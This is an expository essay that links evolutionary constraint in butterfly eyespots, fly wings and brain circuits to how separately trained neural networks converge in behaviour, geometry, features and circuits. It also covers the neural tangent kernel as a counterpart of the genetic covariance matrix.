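Each eyespot on the wings of the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has a white centre surrounded by a black ring and a gold one. All the eyespots develop in much the same way, and when breeders select on one, the others change too. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) compared two attempts to change eyespots independently of each other. One experiment, which Patrícia Beldade and two colleagues first reported in 2002, selected on the sizes of two forewing eyespots.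 The other selected on the colours of two hindwing eyespots, defined by how much of each was black.

Both experiments lasted ten generations. In some lines the breeders selected for the same change in both eyespots, and in others for opposite changes, such as one larger and one smaller. Every line had a replicate. In each generation the breeders chose the 35 to 40 females with the most extreme eyespots and mated them with randomly chosen males.

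| | Eyespot size | Eyespot colour |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation between the two eyespots | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Genetic correlation, with standard error | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.15 |
| Change after selection in the same direction, in standard deviations | about 4 to 6 | about 2 to 3 |
| Response per unit of selection, same direction | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Response per unit of selection, opposite directions | 0.20 to 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

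The butterflies readily evolved combinations of large and small eyespots that had not existed in the starting population. No comparable combinations of black and gold appeared, and some lines showed no significant response.

We can work out roughly what the correlations predict. The response per unit of selection depends on how much of the variation is heritable. Suppose that the two eyespots vary equally and are equally heritable, with an observed correlation p and a genetic correlation g. Selection in the same direction acts on their sum, whose total variance is proportional to 1 + p and whose heritable variance is proportional to 1 + g. Selection in opposite directions acts on their difference, for which the corresponding figures are 1 − p and 1 − g. The response to opposite selection, as a fraction of the response to selection in the same direction, should then be:

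[(1 − g) / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 + g) / (1 + p)]

The correlations predicted fractions of 0.84 for size and 0.47 for colour. The actual fractions, averaged over the lines, were about 0.96 and 0.17. Size therefore evolved about as freely as predicted, and colour much less freely.

However, the estimated genetic correlation for colour, 0.68, is imprecise. A true value of 0.87 would produce the observed fraction of 0.17, and it is less than one and a half standard errors above the estimate. So the correlation may have been unusually strong, and ten generations are too few to tell whether the change is impossible or only very slow.

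The best evidence that development is responsible is how the eyespots form. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a signal that spreads through the surrounding tissue, and a stronger signal makes a larger eyespot. Colour depends on the signal concentration at which the surrounding cells turn black instead of gold. Each eyespot has its own signalling centre, so its size can change separately, but this colour threshold appears to be the same across much of the wing.

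Allen and colleagues tested this by pricking the wings of pupae in a place where eyespots do not normally grow, which makes one form there. In the lines bred for blacker eyespots, these extra eyespots were blacker too, although they were on the forewing and the breeders had selected on hindwing eyespots. Similarly, in related species, eyespots on one wing often differ in size but tend to share the same balance of black and gold.

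Allen and colleagues could not exclude other explanations. Past selection may have favoured particular combinations of eyespot sizes, producing correlations that broke up easily once the breeders selected against them. The starting population may also, by chance, have contained rare variants that separate the sizes of eyespots but none that separate their colours.

In 2002 Beldade and her colleagues took the size experiment as evidence that natural selection, rather than internal constraint, was mainly responsible for the variety of wing patterns. The colour experiment would have suggested nearly the opposite. Measurements of the unselected butterflies were too imprecise to show this difference between the two traits, but ten generations of selective breeding revealed it.

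### Forty million years of fly wings

Breeding experiments show how a population can change now, but not whether the same limits matter over millions of years. To investigate this, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, measured more than 50,000 wings of fruit flies and their relatives. They recorded the positions of 12 points where wing veins meet and used them to calculate wing size and 20 independent measures of shape. They then compared the variation that new mutations produce in one species with the differences that have evolved among more than a hundred species.

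Mutational variance explained 92 per cent of the variation in how fast different aspects of wing shape had evolved. The slope on logarithmic axes was 1.02, so if mutation produced twice as much variance in one aspect of shape as in another, species had diverged in it about twice as fast.

If a shortage of mutations had limited the evolution of wings, they should have evolved much faster than they did, so the evidence that wings evolve wherever mutation allows is weaker than it looks. Houle and colleagues calculated that 187 generations of mutation produce as much variance as a million years, or about ten million generations, of evolution among species. Wings changed by an average of only 0.7 genetic standard deviations per million years, while breeders have achieved changes of several standard deviations in tens of generations. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance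 in fly wings* similarly found that, even assuming only one generation a year, the differences among species are about 10,000 times smaller than random drift alone should have produced.

The constraint explanation could still hold if nearly all mutations affecting the wing also do harm elsewhere in the body, leaving very few usable. But the match would then persist only if the share of harmful mutations were about the same for every aspect of wing shape, which Houle and colleagues found implausible.

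Two papers from 2026 instead attribute the slow pace to selection on something other than wing shape. Brändén and De Lisle found that selection against unusual wings is strongest in the directions in which wings vary most, as expected if the genes that change wing shape also damage other traits. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) showed that selection on size alone could explain both the match with mutation and the slow rate. Many mutations that change a wing's size also change its shape, so selection on size would limit which shape changes could spread.

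Selection could also have shaped development. If selection has long tolerated some changes of shape more than others, development may have evolved so that mutations tend to produce the tolerated ones. Houle and colleagues consider this possible, but note that models of how mutational effects evolve often fail to produce this match between mutation and selection.

Evidence from another fly family makes simple constraint a less likely explanation. *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* found that developmental variation matched the long-term divergence of wings in these flies. If development simply prevented other changes, recent local differences should match developmental variation too. But the shape change caused by rearing temperature captured only 9 per cent of that variation, and the change associated with latitude captured 14 per cent, compared with 5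 per cent for a random direction. Populations seem to have adapted to climate largely in directions that development does not favour.

The fly studies therefore rule out a simple shortage of variation, but they do not establish why the match exists. Although the relationship accounts for 92 per cent of the variance and predicts very well which wing features will diverge most, it is much less useful for explaining why those features diverge.

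### Could selection have produced the coupling?

The rules of the competition that Avin and colleagues simulated show how selection might have tied brain parts together. Each simulated animal has a brain with three components and a fixed degree of developmental coupling, D. When an offspring mutates, the program draws one random factor for the whole brain, m₀, and another for each component, mⱼ. The new size of each component is then:

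new size = old size × [D × m₀ + (1 − D) × mⱼ]

If D is 1, all three components grow or shrink by the same percentage, and if D is 0, each changes independently. An animal's fitness is the benefit it gets from each component, minus a penalty for every unit of brain tissue. The least fit animals die in each generation.

Avin and colleagues started with 100 uncoupled animals (D = 0), 100 half-coupled (D = 0.5) and 100 fully coupled (D = 1), and let them compete to see which kind of development would win. Offspring inherit their parent's D unchanged, so coupling evolves only in the sense that one type replaces another. The simulation does not show how coupling would first arise.

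A short calculation explains much of what happened. Suppose all three components start at the same size and each random factor has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The table gives the resulting standard deviation of fitness among offspring. The larger it is, the more variation selection has to act on.

| Effect on fitness of enlarging each component | D = 0 | D = 0.5 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beneficial: (1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3 |
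| One beneficial, one harmful: (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0 |

When a larger brain is better in every part, coupled animals produce both the best and the worst offspring, and the best take over. When one part should grow and another should shrink, coupled animals cannot make the change. In the simulations too, coupled brains tended to win when all the components were worth enlarging or none were, and uncoupled brains tended to win when only some were.

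Half-coupled animals rarely won. Avin and colleagues attribute this to conflict between mutations that affect the whole brain and those that affect one part. The formula also puts these animals at a disadvantage, because averaging two independent random factors halves the variance of each component. The failure of partial coupling may therefore be weak evidence about real brains.

The model is also a limited test of the idea that animals need well-matched brain parts. Its setting for functional dependence makes the components similarly valuable, but an animal is not penalized for having one large component and one small one. It therefore tests whether selection pushes the parts in the same direction.

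When Avin and colleagues changed the environment at random every two generations, coupled and uncoupled animals were about equally likely to persist for 150 generations. When they limited total brain size, uncoupled animals did better, because the limit made it too hard to enlarge the whole brain. If real brains behave similarly, development may tie parts together because an animal's ancestors usually benefited when those parts changed together. The same ties would then slow evolution whenever selection favoured a change in only one part.

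### Similar circuits in birds and mammals

Selection may also produce similar brain circuits through different kinds of development. In mammals, the pallium (the upper part of the forebrain) includes the six-layered neocortex. Birds lack this layered structure, but their pallium processes sights and sounds through circuits that resemble those of mammals.

In 2025 *Science* published several studies of how these structures form. A team led by Fernando García-Moreno compared chicks, geckos and mice, and found that neurons with corresponding positions in the circuits form at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain. Another team, led by Henrik Kaessmann, compared the cell types of chickens, mice and reptiles, and found that two regions of the chicken pallium that start in different places acquire similar patterns of gene activity late in development.

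García-Moreno's team concluded that the circuits probably became similar by convergence. If so, birds and mammals did not inherit the finished circuit from their common ancestor, and a shared schedule of neuron production cannot explain the resemblance. The demands of processing sights and sounds would then be a more likely explanation. But development can change while the structure it builds stays the same, so different developmental routes do not by themselves prove that the circuits evolved separately. Researchers can breed a new line of guppies, but they cannot breed birds and mammals again from their common ancestor to see whether the same circuits would return.

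## What do separately trained networks share?

Separately trained networks tend to agree on which inputs are broadly alike, and many features in one network have close counterparts in another. They agree much less on fine distinctions and exact distances between inputs, and their individual neurons rarely match. Researchers can test what networks share by retraining with a new seed or a different architecture, but they still disagree about how much is shared, largely because they measure it in different ways.

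Two networks can match at four levels. Their behaviour matches if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. An input's representation is the list of activations it produces in a layer. The geometry of the two networks' representations matches if inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. Their features match if they represent the same properties of the input, and their circuits match if they compute those features in the same way.

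### The same outputs from different representations

Networks that behave identically can still differ in their internal geometry. Suppose a network's last layer has two units, and its output is 4 times the first activation plus 3 times the second. Pictures A, B and C produce the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), so A's nearest neighbour is B. A second network is identical except that its first activation is always twice as large and is multiplied by 2 instead of 4. The two networks give the same output for every picture, but in the second network B lies at (2, 0), so A's nearest neighbour is C.

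Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tested how much this freedom matters. They trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, from different random starts. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours or distances by the standards set in advance, however many training examples they had. When a penalty on large weights was added, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Larger image networks agreed more than the theory suggested. Even without the penalty, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours after training on 250,000 images.

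Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also point to two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their representations did not match. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of similar internal structure.

### Two measures of geometry

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares which inputs each network places close together. Researchers run the same n inputs through both networks, list the k nearest neighbours of each input in each network, and count how many appear on both lists:

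overlap = average of (shared neighbours ÷ k)

The score ignores how far away the neighbours are. Its null baseline, the average score two unrelated networks would get by chance, is k ÷ (n − 1), or about 0.01 with k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the similarities at once. For each network, researchers make a table with an entry for every pair of inputs, obtained by multiplying the two inputs' activations unit by unit and adding the results. They then centre the table, so that each row and column sums to zero. If A and B are the two centred tables,

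CKA = (sum of the products of matching entries) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other.

The CKA score expected by chance depends on the networks being compared. Shuffling the inputs of one network gives an average score of √(P₁ × P₂) ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and P₁ and P₂ measure roughly how many directions each network's activations vary in. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks score 0.02 if P₁ and P₂ are both 20, but 0.39 if both are 400. Larger networks can therefore look more alike because their activations vary in more directions.

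### Do text and image networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge towards a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. One of their arguments was that harder tasks leave fewer good solutions. For their main evidence, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models, and found that the representations of better language models overlapped more with those of the vision networks.

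The overlap was small in absolute terms. Koepke and colleagues measured it at 0.135 for one vision network and one language model, which means the two shared, on average, 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much of the trend came from the rising baseline. They repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, recalculated the score, and took roughly the level that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded as the new zero:

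calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Gröger and colleagues also corrected for a second source of inflation. Researchers often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore searched for the best match again after each shuffle. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall geometry.

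In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A picture of a car may have another vehicle as its neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues kept the original pictures but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million others. The overlap between text and image networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of the set as neighbours, the agreement between text and image networks stayed stable as the set grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues described was probably agreement on broad categories.

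More detailed captions increased the agreement between text and image networks, but it stayed below the agreement between vision networks. With captions of up to 500 words, it reached 83 to 92 per cent of that level when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects broad differences between inputs, but only 51 to 58 per cent on a measure that compares the ranking of all the distances.

Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs. They argue that overlap falls in larger sets partly because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the input, so comparing them tests finer distinctions. But they found that the fall depends heavily on which networks are compared. The table converts their median slopes into the change in overlap when the set is ten times as large.

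| Networks compared | Change in ten-neighbour overlap |
|---|---|
| Two language models that differ only in seed | −2% |
| Two vision models | −38% |
| A vision model and a language model | −73% |
| Unrelated networks | −90% |

Networks that differ only in their random seed are about equally similar at every scale tested, even when small neighbourhoods are compared. Text and image networks, however, lose most of their agreement with each other as the comparison becomes finer.

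*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raised a different objection to the conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest to each other, while CKA covers relationships across the whole set and also depends on how similar the inputs are. A difference between the two results could therefore come from either the scale of the comparison or the use of distances. To compare relationships across the whole set without comparing distances, the study used a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. More capable networks also shared more of these links.

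They then gave less credit to a shared link or neighbour if the two networks disagreed about its length. A 5 per cent difference in length removed about 5 per cent of the credit at the mildest setting, about two-fifths at a setting ten times stricter, and nearly all of it at one a hundred times stricter. The neighbour score fell to 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value at these three settings. Its rise with capability also weakened, which is more informative because such strict tests are bound to lower the score.

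The spanning tree was a poor test of overall structure. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of those that vision and language models shared. The other links usually matched more often than chance, but there was no established trend with model size.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the calibration that had weakened the CKA trend. The threshold for the best-matching layers tends to follow the layer with the highest chance score, which may not be the layer that matches best. In one family of language models, which had only three sizes, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layer in advance and processed the activations as Huh's team had, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of four families. It therefore remains unclear whether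 the overall geometry converges.

Even the trend in neighbour overlap is not robust. In one model family, at a fixed layer, the correlation between overlap and model size was 0.84 with extreme activations clipped, as in the analysis by Huh's team, and −0.92 without clipping. Koepke and colleagues found that for recent language models, overlap with vision networks no longer rises with scores on reasoning tests, though it still rises somewhat with simpler measures of language ability. The evidence that text and image networks share broad categories is therefore good, but the evidence that they are converging on one representation as they improve is much weaker.

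### What 162 vision models have in common

A single similarity score does not identify what two networks have in common. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke the representational geometry of 162 vision models into separate dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred across the models. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 from each of 1,854 object categories, and took the activations from each model's second-to-last layer.

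For each model, they first calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs:

similarity = exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

This similarity is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 for distant ones, with σ setting how quickly it falls. They then approximated each model's table of similarities using 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a non-negative number. Multiplying two photographs' numbers on each dimension and adding the 50 products gives approximately their similarity. A dimension might give high numbers to animals and low numbers to everything else.

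To compare two models, the researchers matched their dimensions one to one. They scored each match by the squared cosine between the two dimensions' lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. A dimension's universality score is its average match score across the other 161 models, corrected for the score expected if the photographs were shuffled.

The dimensions' universality scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Independent runs of the same model reached a median of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension had only about 64 per cent of the agreement that the method could realistically detect. Each score is an average, so 0.5 could mean a moderate match in every model, or a perfect match in half of them and none in the rest. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored close to zero.

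Mahner and colleagues then asked people to look at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. People could recognise no pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped photographs by the kind of object or concept, sometimes along with visual appearance. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78 per cent of the variation was between object categories. In the least universal tenth, about 71 per cent was within categories, for example in texture, viewpoint or colour.

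At three earlier depths, the more universal dimensions were again easier to interpret, and they had more to do with concepts in deeper layers. This does not conflict with the recurrence of edge detectors, the textbook example of a shared visual feature, because edge detectors belong to the early layers.

To find out why some models had more universal dimensions than others, the researchers averaged each model's scores and compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect.

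| What differed | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | No significant effect; about 7% of variance explained |
| Visual task | 23 | Significant effect; about 60% of variance explained |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 | Large difference, not significant after correction |
| Use of captions in training | 9 | About 38% of variance explained, not significant |
| Smaller or larger image collection | 12 | No detectable effect |
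| Source of captioned images | 7 | Less variation than in random groups of seven |
| Number of weights | 162 | Correlation 0.08 |
| Accuracy at recognising objects | 101 | Correlation −0.04 |

Mahner and colleagues concluded that no single design choice accounts for universality. The evidence for this is good for model size and accuracy, but weaker for the training task. Among the 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and training to remove noise from pictures gave the lowest score. The comparisons of learning methods and captions included so few models that they could easily have missed real effects. Training data can also matter. In a separate comparison of four models, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

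The choice of models also affects the score. Many of the 162 models were trained to recognise objects or match pictures with captions. A dimension that is essential for judging depth could score low because few of the models were trained on tasks that require it. The photographs, each centred on one object, may similarly favour dimensions that sort objects into kinds. Repeating the analysis with cluttered scenes largely preserved the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.81, but those pictures also came from a collection built around objects.

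A dimension's universality was almost unrelated to its importance in the model. The researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the table of similarities. The correlation between this loss and universality was 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions and 0.08 within a typical model. The dimensions peculiar to one model therefore contribute about as much to its geometry as those it shares with other models.

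Models with more universal dimensions resembled primates more closely. They were better at predicting activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (correlation 0.74) and which of three pictures people would choose as the odd one out (0.76). Mahner and colleagues suggest that the universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself. But people took the photographs and chose the object categories, so the dimensions may partly reflect what interests people.

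### Matching neurons and features

The search for matching features began with individual neurons. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture from different seeds and paired neurons whose activations rose and fell together. Only some features recurred reliably. In 2020 Olah and colleagues hypothesized that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality. They had examples, such as curve detectors in several image networks, but no systematic survey. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 language models trained from different seeds and found that only a small share of neurons had consistent counterparts.

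Neurons may be the wrong unit to compare. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and two networks could represent the same feature as differently weighted combinations of neurons. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

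Each direction d is a candidate feature, and f is how strongly it is active. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare two small language models with different architectures. Pythia is a Transformer, in which each position in a text can retrieve information directly from earlier positions. Mamba keeps a running summary, called its state, which it updates with each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models. They then ran a million tokens through both models and, for every Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely.

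The best match among more than half a million candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, so a control comparison matched Pythia's features against a random autoencoder. Two further comparisons measured how much the features change when the architecture stays the same.

| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A new autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
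| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A random autoencoder | below 0.2 |

Retraining only the autoencoder reduces the average match between features from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing the language model's seed reduces it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by a further 0.044. So retraining the autoencoder accounts for more of the mismatch than changing the seed and the architecture together. Matching individual neurons instead of features gives an average of only 0.291, compared with 0.078 by chance.

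The matching features also tended to appear at similar relative depths. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and a feature in a given Pythia layer usually had its match near the Mamba layer with twice that number. For example, both models had a feature for the phrase "more or less", in layer 6 of Pythia and layer 12 of Mamba. This is good evidence that many of the same features develop in different architectures. Both models learned from the same text, however, so it does not establish that these features would also develop in models trained on different data.

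### Checking the autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can make two networks look less alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the autoencoder's seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30 per cent of them appeared under different seeds. A feature that autoencoders find in one network but not in another may therefore still exist in both.

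This can be consistent with the average of 0.806 in the Pythia experiment, because an average correlation with the best available match can be high even when many features lack a true counterpart. The type of autoencoder also matters. Paulo and Belrose found an older type more stable than the newer one that activates a fixed number of features at a time, and Wang and colleagues used the older type for their main results. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break up a network's activations, rather than as a complete list of what the network uses.

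The opposite error is also possible, because an autoencoder can find features that seem meaningful in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that automatic scores of how interpretable the features are do not distinguish trained networks from ones with random weights. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so features that respond to particular words need not result from training.

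Evidence that training produced a shared feature should therefore include a comparison with untrained networks. Mahner and colleagues made this comparison, and the untrained networks scored close to zero. The random baseline in the Pythia experiment replaced the autoencoder but kept the trained language model, so it rules out chance matches but not similarities that existed before training.

### Matching circuits

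The best-known circuit in language models is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared and the text reaches "Mrs" again, the circuit makes "Dalloway" a more likely prediction. In a Transformer, one component marks each position with the token before it, so the position of "Dalloway" is marked with "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, a later component finds the position with that mark and retrieves "Dalloway" from it.

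Mamba cannot look back at earlier positions in this way, but Wang and colleagues found induction circuits in it with a similar structure. Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late, when it processes the next token. A small layer that mixes neighbouring positions makes this possible. In the example, Mamba could store "Mrs" together with "Dalloway", much as the Transformer does. The researchers did not see this delay when Transformers pass information between tokens.

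There is less evidence for shared circuits than for shared features or geometry. The comparison between Pythia and Mamba is qualitative and gives no score to compare with a null baseline. Both models also learned to predict the same text, in which names and phrases often repeat. That repetition could explain why both have an induction circuit, but so could something their architectures or training methods share.

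## What corresponds to constraint, selection and ancestry in a trained network?

Constraint, selection and ancestry each have a close but inexact counterpart in the training of a neural network. Developmental constraint corresponds most closely to learning bias, the tendency of an architecture, initialisation and optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) to reach some solutions more readily than others. Selection corresponds most closely to task demand, meaning what a network must compute to reach a low loss. A network has an ancestor in the relevant sense only if it started from another network's trained weights. Researchers who compare networks with organisms have mostly drawn looser parallels, and they disagree about whether training resembles evolution or development.

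### Is training evolution or development?

In a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Chris Olah treated a network as an organism and its training as evolution. Features that recur in separately trained networks then correspond to convergent evolution, such as that of echolocation in dolphins and bats. Olah noted that the famous cases of convergence involve abilities, whereas these recurring features are internal parts of a network. He thought a shared feature was more like two lineages adopting the same chemical, and a shared circuit like the same mutation arising twice. He warned that the analogies were speculative and that he might not stand by them after more thought.

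Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, compare training with development instead. In their account, the population of published algorithms evolves. Algorithms vary from paper to paper, researchers copy traits from earlier papers, and some traits spread while others disappear. Development is everything that turns the written description of an algorithm into a trained model, from writing the code to adjusting the weights. They admit that the account is qualitative, and that scientists rather than papers may be the units that evolve.

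Their main idea is the "deconstraint", a change to development that lets one part adjust automatically when another part changes. When Kording built networks in 2002, he had to write one piece of code for the loss and another for its gradient, which he worked out by hand. If the two did not match, the model failed. Software now derives the gradient from the loss, so a researcher can try a new loss by changing one piece of code. This ease of invention may help explain why the field began to improve so quickly, but it explains little about which features a network will learn.

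Two image networks with the same published architecture but different random starting weights can both learn edge detectors. Whether we should call those detectors convergent depends on which of these mappings we choose. If training corresponds to evolution, they are convergent, because neither network inherited them. If training corresponds to development, the networks inherited their architecture and training method from earlier papers, and the edge detectors are more like an organ that two species build with the same inherited developmental programme. We can't tell from either label whether the photographs or the architecture produced the edge detectors.

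Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) also likens training to evolution, mainly to argue that researchers who study only the finished network risk telling just-so stories about it. A feature may be left over from an early stage of training, as the human tailbone is left over from a tail. The feature may have mattered only because a later one depended on it, or it may be a side effect.

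Saphra gives an example from her own work, in which her coauthors trained text classifiers from different seeds and found that they fell into clusters that generalised differently. Most obviously, the runs could have settled on different solutions, but one cluster could also have contained slower runs that would later join the other. The team examined several stages of training and found that models central to either cluster became more strongly connected to the rest of it, although some other models moved to the better cluster. She recommends checks of this kind, but notes that causal claims still require interventions.

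*How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) uses another mapping. It simulates organisms whose genes switch one another on and off. Evolution adjusts the strengths of these interactions, as training adjusts weights, and development runs the resulting gene network to turn an embryonic pattern into an adult one. Development therefore corresponds to running a trained network. Selection favoured three target patterns in turn, from a family of 16. Noise and a penalty on connections, which help neural networks cope with unfamiliar data, also helped these populations produce patterns that selection had never favoured. Past selection produced the developmental biases in this simulation, so a mapping that assigns selection and constraint to entirely separate processes is too simple.

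### A counterpart of G

The equation for how gradient descent changes a network's outputs has the same form as the breeder's equation, change = G × β.

Let yᵢ be the network's output for input i, and let Jᵢₖ be how much yᵢ changes per unit of a very small change in weight k. Let gᵢ be how much the loss rises as yᵢ rises while the other outputs stay fixed. One step of gradient descent then works as follows:

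1. The slope of the loss with respect to weight k is the sum of Jᵢₖ × gᵢ over all inputs.
2. Gradient descent changes weight k by −η times that slope, where η is the learning rate.
3. Output i changes by the sum, over all weights, of Jᵢₖ × the change in weight k.

Substituting the second line into the third gives

change in outputs = −η × K × g, where Kᵢⱼ = the sum of Jᵢₖ × Jⱼₖ over all weights

K is the neural tangent kernel, which *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) derives from the chain rule in the same way. The entry of K for two inputs measures how much a step that changes the output for one also changes the output for the other. Since lower loss corresponds to higher fitness, −g corresponds to β and K to G. The equation is accurate only for small steps.

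One simple example is a network with two weights that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Picture A is (1, 0) and picture B is (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity of the output to each weight is the corresponding number in the picture, so K is 1 for each picture with itself and 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 for the pair. A cruder network has one weight and computes y = w(x₁ + x₂). Its sensitivity is 1 for A and 1.4 for B, so K is 1 for A with itself, 1.96 for B with itself and 1.4 for the pair. The table shows the change in the outputs for A and B in one step, divided by the learning rate.

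| Change the loss favours, −g | Network with two weights | Network with one weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) | (1, 1.4) |
| (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) | (−0.4, −0.56) |
| (1.4, −1) | (0.6, 0.12) | (0, 0) |

The network with two weights can move its outputs for A and B apart, but only slowly, like brain regions with a high genetic covariance. The network with one weight always gives B 1.4 times the output it gives A, even if another ratio would greatly reduce the loss. In the bottom row, the two demands cancel and the outputs don't change. Geneticists define an absolute genetic constraint in the same way, as a combination of traits for which G contains no variance (*Visualizing genetic constraints*, 2013).

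K also fits the definition of developmental bias. If we added a small random number to every weight, independently and with the same variance, the outputs would vary and covary in proportion to K. So K describes which changes in behaviour random changes to the weights would most readily produce. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) gives the general formula for the covariance of traits, J × the covariance of genes × J transposed. K is the case in which all the "genes", here the weights, vary equally and independently. In this respect, K is closer to the variation that new mutations produce, which Houle and colleagues measured in fly wings, than to the variation already present in a population.

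The loss depends on a network's outputs, so it puts no direct pressure on an internal feature such as an edge detector. The feature changes because the weights that alter it also alter the outputs. In terms of the breeder's equation, this is a correlated response, like the longer bills of the finches. But an edge detector may be how the network produces better outputs, so it isn't necessarily a useless by-product.

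### What Frank's law adds

Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, reached a similar match by another route. The Price equation divides any change in a population's average into a part due to some variants leaving more descendants and a part due to descendants differing from their parents. Frank rewrites it as

change = M × f + b + ξ

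Here f is the slope of performance, M rescales and couples the responses to that slope, b covers changes that do not come directly from it, and ξ is noise. M is the covariance matrix of the traits in natural selection, and the learning rate times the identity matrix in plain gradient descent.

On Frank's account, gradient descent seems to have no counterpart of genetic covariance, because each weight responds only to its own slope. This is consistent with the derivation of K, because Frank's equation describes the weights and K describes the outputs. Multiplying his M on both sides by the sensitivities J gives J × M × J transposed, which for plain gradient descent is ηK. The coupling appears only in the outputs. Outputs are the right level for a comparison with brains, since biologists measure the sizes of brain regions, which correspond to outputs more than to weights.

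Frank's version also shows what happens when the optimiser changes. Adam, a widely used optimiser, takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large. This makes the entries of M differ between weights, as though some genes varied more than others, which changes how the same architecture couples its outputs. Adam also adds momentum from earlier steps, which is part of b.

A penalty on large weights is harder to classify. Frank puts it in b, because it pulls every weight towards zero regardless of the data. But with plain gradient descent, adding the penalty to the loss instead produces the same steps. It is better to count it as learning bias, because it favours some sets of weights over others that do the task equally well. It can have a large effect, as it did in the linear autoencoders that Shi and colleagues trained.

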